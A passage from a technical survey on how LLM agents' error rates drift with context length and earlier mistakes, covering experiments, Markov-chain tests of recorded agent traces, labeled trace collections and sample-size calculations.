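*ATLAS* (2026) reports that most of the 26 models tested lost a roughly constant amount of performance each time the context doubled between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. If agents' error rates follow the same pattern, drift is fastest early in a run. At 1,000 tokens per step, the context takes 8 steps to grow from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but 64 steps to grow from 64,000 to 128,000. A drift test should therefore use narrower windows at the start of a run. Beyond 128,000 tokens, some models' performance dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5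 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models without such a drop.

Retrieval is close to solved in the best models. On a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Other skills may not hold up as well. *LEAPS* (2026) found that between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, models lost much more performance on tracking a changing state and learning patterns than on recall. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) found that length lowered scores more when the evidence was broad or scattered, though the extra loss was only about 0.9 points over the middle half of the length range. A single drift rate for all of an agent's steps would hide these differences.

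### Fewer tokens or fewer steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* describes an attempt to separate the effects of the number of steps and the number of tokens. Models received the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single turn. Each doubling in the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% in a single turn. The paper concludes that steps, not long contexts, cause the decline.

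That conclusion is too strong. Shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed. When Sinha and colleagues deleted old turns that the model did not need, performance improved. Runs also had at most 32 operations, so even the full histories were probably too short for length to do much harm.

The paper also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that accuracy never recovered after a first error. Much of this fall could therefore come from wrong values carried forward.

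Du and colleagues had better results from shortening the context because they kept the evidence needed to solve the problem. They had Mistral recite that evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without them.

### Duplicates in a 400-step ledger

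In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Thomas Serval measured several kinds of error within the same long runs. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code and two numbers. The model had to number the record, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's own answers stayed in its context. The experiment included 20 runs on each of two machines.

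On the first machine, the hazard of a first duplicate-recognition error rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The second machine gave nearly the same result. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Copying and arithmetic errors were 1.3 times as frequent in the second half as in the first on one machine (interval 0.82 to 2.3) and 1.5 times as frequent on the other (1.0 to 2.6). Both intervals are compatible with no change or with a doubling.

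A window test would correctly find drift in duplicate recognition, but the steps in the two halves were not equally difficult. The repeats came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original, and the two longest distances occurred only after step 200. The following counts from the first machine include all errors, not just the first in each run:

| Kind of record | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
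|---|---|---|
| Repeat after 5 or 40 steps | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 4 of 100 (4.0%) |
| Repeat after 150 steps | None to recognize | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Repeat after 300 steps | None to recognize | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| New code | 1 of 3,860 (0.03%) | 39 of 3,740 (1.0%) |

Total errors rose from 8 to 71. Of the 63 extra errors, 28 came from long-distance repeats, which reflect a harder task rather than drift at constant difficulty. At short distances, where a fair comparison is possible, the observed error rate did not rise. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −7.5 to +3.9 percentage points, so a modest increase is still possible.

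The false alarms on new codes are harder to explain. On average, the model had to compare each new code with about three times as many earlier codes in the second half as in the first. If each comparison had the same small chance of a false match, false alarms would have roughly tripled, but they rose about fortyfold. The longer context could be responsible, or confusion between stored codes could grow faster than their number. Earlier false alarms could also have made later ones more likely.

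Serval checked the last possibility by counting only steps before a run's first error of any kind. The duplicate-error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on the first machine, and it rose similarly on the second. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain the whole rise. But these counts are tiny and still include the long-distance repeats, so they don't establish a context-length effect.

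### A little irrelevant text before each record

The counter had been perfect, but it was easy to disrupt. In another set of runs, Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and fake codes before each new record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. The block did not stay in the history, so the prompt at step 100 was only about 800 tokens longer than usual. On the second machine, 63% of all the counters in these runs were wrong.

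Length can't be the main reason, because without the block the context grew by far more than 800 tokens between step 100 and step 400, and the counter never failed. The block came between the model's last answer and the new record, so it may have disrupted the pattern of adding one to the previous line. Copying and arithmetic errors did not clearly increase.

Useful text had a similar drawback. Listing the codes seen so far cut duplicate-recognition errors by about three quarters on the second machine, but it also broke the counter in all 20 runs. A test that combines all errors into a single state could miss these opposite effects.

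### A false counter carried forward

Serval also planted a single mistake in runs without the irrelevant text. Shortly after step 100, he set the counter in the model's latest answer to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the counter was still too high by exactly 10 after another 16 to 20 steps. When he put an exact reminder of the last valid count before every later record, the counter was right again within two steps in all 20 runs.

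After the first wrong answer, each step was correct given the number before it, so the run stayed in the error state without any new step errors. Scoring against the true count marks all of those later answers wrong, which makes the run look like an extreme case of self-conditioning.

Let dₜ be the written counter minus the true count at step t. The model adds 1 to the written counter and the true count also rises by 1, so

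dₜ₊₁ = dₜ

An offset of 10 stays at 10, and the next answer depends only on the latest one. A first-order Markov chain can represent this, with a recovery probability of zero without the reminder and at least one half per step with it.

The trial is mild evidence against a longer memory. Right after the change, the context contained about 100 correct counters and one false one, and the model continued from the false one. However, the instructions were to keep a running count, so continuing from the last number was a reasonable way to follow them.

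Self-conditioning would produce new mistakes, such as a skipped count that changed the offset from 10 to 9. No such change persisted in roughly 400 steps, which suggests that these mistakes occur at a rate below about 1% per step. A smaller increase in errors is possible, and one false number among 100 correct ones may be too little to trigger the effect. A better test would compare the arithmetic in runs with and without the false counter, because a wrong sum can't be the old mistake carried forward.

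A related trial gives limited evidence on whether the risk of error stays higher after a repair. Serval put the irrelevant block before every record and gave one exact reminder after the first counter error. In 8 of the 15 runs with an error, the counter was then right for at least five steps, but in 4 of those 8 it later failed again. The runs already had a risk of about 0.6% per step before their first error, and that risk alone would produce up to about four relapses in the remaining steps. These eight runs therefore give no sign of extra risk after a repair, though they are too few to rule it out.

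### Crossing context length with error share

A factorial experiment can separate the context-length effect from self-conditioning by testing every combination of short and long contexts with correct and partly wrong histories. In this invented example, the figures are error rates at the same test steps:

| Context length | No earlier answers wrong | 25% of earlier answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2% | 6% |
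| 64,000 tokens | 4% | 12% |

Ordinary traces mostly provide data for the top-left cell early in a run and the bottom-right cell late in it. They would show a sixfold rise in the error rate without separating the effects of context length and earlier mistakes. With all four cells, we can see that the longer context doubles the error rate and the earlier mistakes triple it.

Every cell should have the same number of turns. If the longer history had 320 turns instead of 40, a 25% error share would mean 80 mistakes instead of 10, and the step number would change too. Researchers can lengthen the context by adding ordinary, unrelated prose to the tool outputs. This padding should come before the information the test step needs, so that the information stays the same distance from the end. Outdated values and stored items should also be the same in every cell, or the work would be harder in the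 longer contexts. The last several turns should be correct in every cell, so that each run is on track when the test step begins.

A logistic regression can then estimate the effects:

logit P(error) = uₖ + βx + θe + γex

Here uₖ is the difficulty of test step k, x is the number of times the context has doubled from 8,000 tokens, and e is the share of earlier answers that are wrong. β is the effect of context length in an error-free history, θ is the effect of earlier errors at 8,000 tokens, and γ measures whether that effect grows with context length. If only β is above zero, a Markov chain whose probabilities change with length is enough. If θ is above zero even when the latest turns are correct, the "on track" state omits something about the past that affects later errors.

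Sinha and colleagues used a similar design, but the number of turns and the number of tokens grew together in their task. Zhang and colleagues varied length, filler and position, but not the model's own mistakes.

The experiment needs many test steps because agents' error rates per step are low. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 4% one with 80% power takes about 1,140 test steps in each cell. Detecting that earlier mistakes raise the odds of an error twice as much in the long context as in the short one would take roughly 1,700. Using the same test steps in all four cells can reduce these numbers because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

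## Testing recorded agent traces

Analyzing recorded traces takes fewer resources than running new experiments, and the tests described earlier apply to them directly. However, nobody appears to have published a test of the Markov assumption on real agent traces labeled as on track or in error. The published tests used either simulated traces or real ones with other labels, such as the tool an agent called.

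### A check that works on simulated traces

The software from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, called TraceToChain and published in April 2026, turns raw traces into an accept-or-reject decision. It works as follows:

1. Describe each step by features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry.
2. Group similar steps into clusters, which become the states. The software tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that gives the most compact and best separated groups.
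3. Count the moves between states, adding 1 to each count so that no possible move gets a probability of zero.
4. Compare the first-order and second-order tables by AIC.
5. Compare the number of steps successful runs took with the number the fitted chain predicts. This is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

The software accepts the chain only if the first-order table has the lower AIC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value is above 0.05.

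In simulations, the AIC comparison rejected the first-order table for all 15 sets of traces from second-order chains, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected it for none. Both checks accepted all 30 sets from a first-order chain. Completion times are a poor test for memory because an agent's moves can depend heavily on its history without changing how long it takes to finish. The software had also fitted each chain to the same traces used to test it, which makes a close match more likely.

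The simulations don't show whether AIC would detect modest memory, because the simulated memory was so strong that the second-order table's AIC was lower by more than 1,300 points. With five states plus success and failure, the second-order table has 120 more free probabilities, so its AIC is lower only if G² exceeds 240. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test rejects the first-order table at 147.

TraceToChain also accepted chains for seven agent frameworks, but the traces were synthetic. In one check, the fitted chains generated the traces. In another, a known Markov chain generated 400 traces per framework, half for fitting and half for testing. The predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of those in the test traces at every number of steps. These results show that the software can recover a Markov chain where one exists, but not whether real agents follow one. The paper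 leaves raw traces from SWE-bench (repairing software) and τ-bench (customer service) for later work, because the step features first need stable definitions.

### Real traces labeled by action or risk

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, labeled each message in twelve public datasets by its role, tool or command. For three of the datasets, they estimated how uncertain the next label is, in bits, when the last k labels are known:

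| Dataset | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

In a first-order chain, the figures would stop falling after k = 1, but in both coding datasets they keep falling. The rise in Mind2Web at k = 2 must be estimation error, since extra information can't make the next label more uncertain on average.

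Predictions on held-out traces support the same conclusion. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty was 1.07 bits when predicting from only the latest label and 0.69 bits when predicting from the last seven. If the extra history had only helped to fit chance patterns, it would have made these predictions worse. A first-order chain of these labels is therefore inadequate, although differences between tasks could explain part of the gap.

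Such differences are clearly a problem in the traces of Dhodapkar and Pishori, who rejected the Markov assumption for levels of safety risk. In their pooled table, a run at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level. The mild level had the higher chance because mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each kind of task, violations were more likely at higher levels. Repeating the Markov test within each kind of task would show how much memory remains.

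*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in models' written reasoning, the chance of an error was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. A two-state Markov chain can have exactly these rates, so they aren't evidence of memory beyond the previous step. Error rates also rose with depth in this task, and the comparison pooled all depths, so depth could explain part of the difference.

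One test supported the Markov assumption. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) used a model to divide reasoning traces into a few hidden states. In most runs of reasoning models, a first-order chain of these states had the best BIC. The paper also compared observed two-step transitions with those the one-step table implies. In the earlier two-state chain, for example, the one-step table implies a 0.38 chance that a run in error will be in error two steps later.

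Two-step transitions matched the Markov prediction more closely in the observed sequences than in randomly shuffled ones. But shuffling removed all dependence between steps, so the comparison shows only that the order of states matters. The shuffled sequences should have kept each run's transition counts, as in the exact test. The model used to identify the states also assumes first-order switching, which may have made the sequences look more Markov than they were.

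### How labels create or remove memory

In the SWE-agent traces, half of all labels are "user:text", which mostly stands for the output of the agent's last command. Commands and replies alternate, so the label just before a new command is nearly always "user:text". Only the label before that one identifies the last command.

Suppose an agent uses only two commands, edit and test. After an edit, it runs a test 80% of the time, and after a test, it runs another 50% of the time. The commands form a first-order Markov chain, but the result of a test depends on how the researcher labels the trace:

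| Labels | Prediction from the latest label | Does the label before it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | Test next: 80% after an edit, 50% after a test | No |
| Commands, with every reply labeled "reply" | Test next: 62% after a reply | Yes, it restores the 80% and 50% |
| "Agent" and "reply" only | The two always alternate | No |

The second set of labels causes the test to reject the Markov assumption, while the third makes rejection impossible. The SWE-agent figures fit this explanation, since uncertainty falls at k = 2, when the last command is first included, and barely changes at k = 3, which usually adds only another reply. It would be better to drop the replies and test whether the command before the last one matters. The improvement with seven labels suggests that it does, unless the earlier commands only help to identify the task.

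The way errors are defined can also introduce dependence on earlier steps. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) count "repeated action" as a type of error, a label that by definition depends on the run's history. They also assume, without testing, that a label depends on only a limited number of steps. An agent that repeats an action from 30 steps earlier could violate that assumption.

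Automatic labels take little effort to produce but miss many mistakes. *LiveClawBench* (2026) counts a tool call as an error if its output contains an error keyword, and describes the resulting rate as a lower bound because it ignores semantic mistakes. A run with an undetected mistake would count as on track. If keyword errors are more common in such runs, past errors would help predict new ones only because they are a sign of the undetected mistake.

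Mistakes can stay hidden for much of a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to their original mistakes. In the 88 runs from one collection, the median gap between the mistake and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length.

Repairs are also easy to mislabel, because a person, tool or agent that reads only the next action may think the problem is gone when it isn't. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 failed runs, but no response fully removed the original mistake. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. If a labeler marks such a run as repaired, the returning error will look like extra risk after a recovery. These were all failed runs, so failed repairs are probably less common in general.

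Adding history to the state labels can stop the test from rejecting the Markov assumption. TraceToChain's retry feature adds history, because a retry implies that an earlier attempt went wrong. This is a legitimate way to build a better state, but a team that tries many sets of labels until one passes may end up with labels too coarse for the test to detect memory. The team should choose its labels using some of the traces and run the test on the rest.

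### Collections with labeled mistakes

Several public collections of agent traces include labels for mistakes. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) labeled every step of 1,000 runs, in which five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, ranging from answering questions to customer service. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 2,790 runs of research agents into stretches of related work and marked the stretches that contained harmful mistakes. They used these runs to build TELBench, a smaller collection for testing whether models can find errors.

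Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs came from two older collections, Who&When and the human-labeled part of MAST. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced another collection, HORIZON, which covers web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks.

| Collection | Runs | What the labels mark | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 1,000 | Each step as correct, neutral or incorrect | 472 |
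| Deep-research traces | 2,790 | Stretches of work with harmful mistakes | Included |
| TELBench | 1,000 | The same | Only if they contain an error |
| Who&When | 184 | One decisive mistake per run | None |
| MAST, human-labeled part | 19 | Types of failure in each run | At least 1 |
| HORIZON | Over 3,100 | Types of failure in each failed run | Included, without error labels |

AgentErrorBench contains annotated failures from ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, so it has no successful runs either.

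AgentProcessBench is the closest fit for testing the Markov assumption, but its labels don't isolate new mistakes. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it is also labeled incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something independent. A long series of incorrect steps therefore isn't evidence of self-conditioning. Counting each unbroken series as one error avoids counting the same mistake repeatedly, but it misses any new mistake made during the series.

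Separate labels for step errors would solve this, but they are hard to produce automatically. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. In the earlier two-state chain, randomly mislabeling just 5% of steps created apparent memory. Human labels aren't perfect either, since two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps.

The deep-research labels have a more serious problem for this purpose, because they leave out mistakes the agent recovered from, and the later effects of those mistakes matter most. The 1,259 traces of Duan and colleagues would be better for studying recovery, since they mark where each error began and ended.

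These collections do show that errors are common in successful runs. In AgentProcessBench, 4% to 14% of steps in successful runs were incorrect, depending on the task source, compared with 32% to 65% in failed runs. Of the successful deep-research runs, 36.9% contained a harmful mistake.

Where errors occur in a trace depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. In AgentProcessBench, first errors on question-answering tasks often came at step 1, while those on customer-service tasks tended to come later. Research agents made relatively few mistakes per stretch of searching and many more when making decisions or writing the final answer. Because agents write their answers at the end, error rates could rise with the step number even if the error rate for each kind of work stays constant. A test for drift should therefore compare steps of the same kind.

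### Why failed runs and first errors are not enough

Collections of failed runs can make a process without memory appear to have it. Suppose every step has a 5% chance of error regardless of history, every run lasts 20 steps, and any error makes the run fail. A researcher who has only the failed runs then looks at step 11. If a run has already made an error, its chance of another is still 5%. If it hasn't, it must make one in its last ten steps, because otherwise it would not be in the collection. Its chance of an error at step 11 is therefore

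0.05 / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 12.5%

Errors appear to make further errors less likely. If failure instead required two errors in a row, the selection would make errors appear to raise the chance of further errors. The direction of the bias depends on how errors lead to failure, which researchers rarely know well enough to correct for.

A collection that labels only the first error can show how the risk of a first error changes during a run. It doesn't label later errors or repairs, so researchers can't use it to compare on-track steps with and without earlier errors.

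The mistakes labeled decisive in Who&When aren't always first errors either. Wang and colleagues traced the failure to a step before the labeled one in 37 of 88 runs and to a later step in 11. In most of those 11, the human label marked a real mistake that the agents repaired, and a later mistake caused the failure. Who&When therefore contains some repaired errors, but its labels don't identify them consistently.

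### A combined regression

With step errors labeled in both successful and failed runs, a single logistic regression can test several assumptions together:

logit P(step error at t + 1) = uₖ + a_w + αsₜ + θrₜ + βxₜ

Here uₖ is the difficulty of task k, and a_w is an intercept for the window of steps that contains step t. The variable sₜ is 1 if the run is in the error state and 0 if it is on track, rₜ is the number of errors repaired so far, and xₜ is the number of times the context has doubled from some starting length.

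| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| α is not zero | Steps are not independent, but the Markov assumption may still hold |
| θ is not zero | The chance of an error depends on past errors as well as the present state |
| The a_w values differ | The process is not time-homogeneous |
| β is not zero | The state leaves out context length, which affects the error rate |
| The uₖ values differ | One transition table cannot describe all the tasks |

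The regression should also include a term for the kind of step, such as searching or writing an answer. A separate regression should model recovery, with time spent in error as an additional variable.

A step should be one turn of the model. Agents can issue several tool calls in one turn, and *EmailBench* (2026) notes that such calls can't show how an agent responds to an error. If the first of three simultaneous calls fails, the model has already written the other two without seeing the failure.

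The count rₜ is essential because self-conditioning can look like drift. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of another. If the chance is q without any earlier errors, the average error rate at step t is approximately

q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q and c both at 0.02, the error rate rises from 2% at step 1 to 5.3% at step 50. These values are illustrative because nobody has fitted the model to data. A regression with only the step number would attribute the whole rise to drift. Adding the number of earlier errors can separate drift from the effect of those errors, because runs at the same step have different counts. In this model, unrepaired errors also affect the error rate, so a researcher testing it would replace rₜ with the number of all earlier errors.

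Step number, context length and earlier errors tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. If the other terms predict 80% of the variation in rₜ, the variance of the estimate of θ is five times what it would be if they predicted none, and the researcher needs about five times as many steps to get the same precision.

Errors also lengthen the context, so fitting the model both with and without xₜ is useful. θ includes any harm that past errors do by lengthening the context if xₜ is left out, but measures only the remaining association if xₜ is included.

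Estimating task effects requires several runs of each task. AgentProcessBench has five runs per task, but each comes from a different model, so the regression also needs a term for the model. With only about 43 steps per task, estimating 200 separate intercepts would bias θ downward, so it would be better to treat the uₖ as random draws.

Differences between runs of the same task could still make θ positive. A random intercept for each run can help, but with short runs the result depends heavily on the distribution assumed for the intercepts.

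### Checking the result

The exact test reshuffles each run while keeping its transition counts, and it doesn't depend on an assumed distribution. If the test shows that error rates differ between on-track steps with few earlier repairs and those with many, stable differences between runs are unlikely to be the cause, but drift still could be.

Held-out prediction tests whether a run's error history helps predict its later errors. The researcher fits the regression with and without rₜ on some tasks and compares the predictions on others. All runs of a task should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model could learn the task's difficulty from its other runs. Even if including rₜ improves the predictions, this doesn't establish that earlier errors cause later ones, since a run's past errors also indicate how hard an unfamiliar task is.

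Accuracy is the wrong measure here. Suppose half of all steps have a 5% chance of error and the other half 8%. The best guess for every step is "no error", so knowing which half a step belongs to doesn't improve accuracy. It lowers the average uncertainty about a step only from 0.347 to 0.344 bits. An effect that matters over a hundred steps can therefore make almost no difference to a prediction score for single steps.

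The strongest check is to replay traces with the earlier errors edited out. The researcher picks a step where the agent has made several errors, fixed them and is back on track, then makes a copy of the history in which it got those steps right the first time, adding neutral text to match the original's length. The model then takes the next step many times from each version, with files and tools restored to the same state each time. A higher error rate with the original history would be direct evidence that errors make later errors more likely even after the agent has fixed them.

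Replay uses the model's own mistakes, so it avoids the main weakness of experiments with planted mistakes. It is practical for code repositories and simulated services but much harder on live websites. The copy without the mistake must also leave out any false belief or bad plan that came from it.

### How many steps a test needs

Suppose the error rate is 5% at steps with few earlier errors and 8% at steps with many. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of independent steps in each group is

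n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060.

Correlation between steps from the same run raises the number of steps each group needs. With 50 steps per run, a within-run correlation of only 0.05 multiplies that number by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 3,650 steps, or 73 runs, per group.

The test needs even more steps when the groups are unequal. If only one step in ten follows many errors, it needs about 6,900 independent steps, compared with 2,120 for equal groups. AgentProcessBench has 8,509 steps, but fewer than 6,000 are outside an error, so it would be too small to detect this difference even if its steps were independent. It could probably detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, which would take about 4,100 steps with the same split, runs of 8.5 steps and a correlation of 0.05.

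These calculations treat each run as belonging to one group. But a long run contributes steps both before and after its errors, so part of its own error rate cancels out and the test needs fewer steps. The correlation between step number and earlier errors increases the number of steps needed. A team can account for both effects by simulating runs with the same lengths and tasks as its own, adding an effect of the size it wants to detect, and counting how often the full regression detects it.
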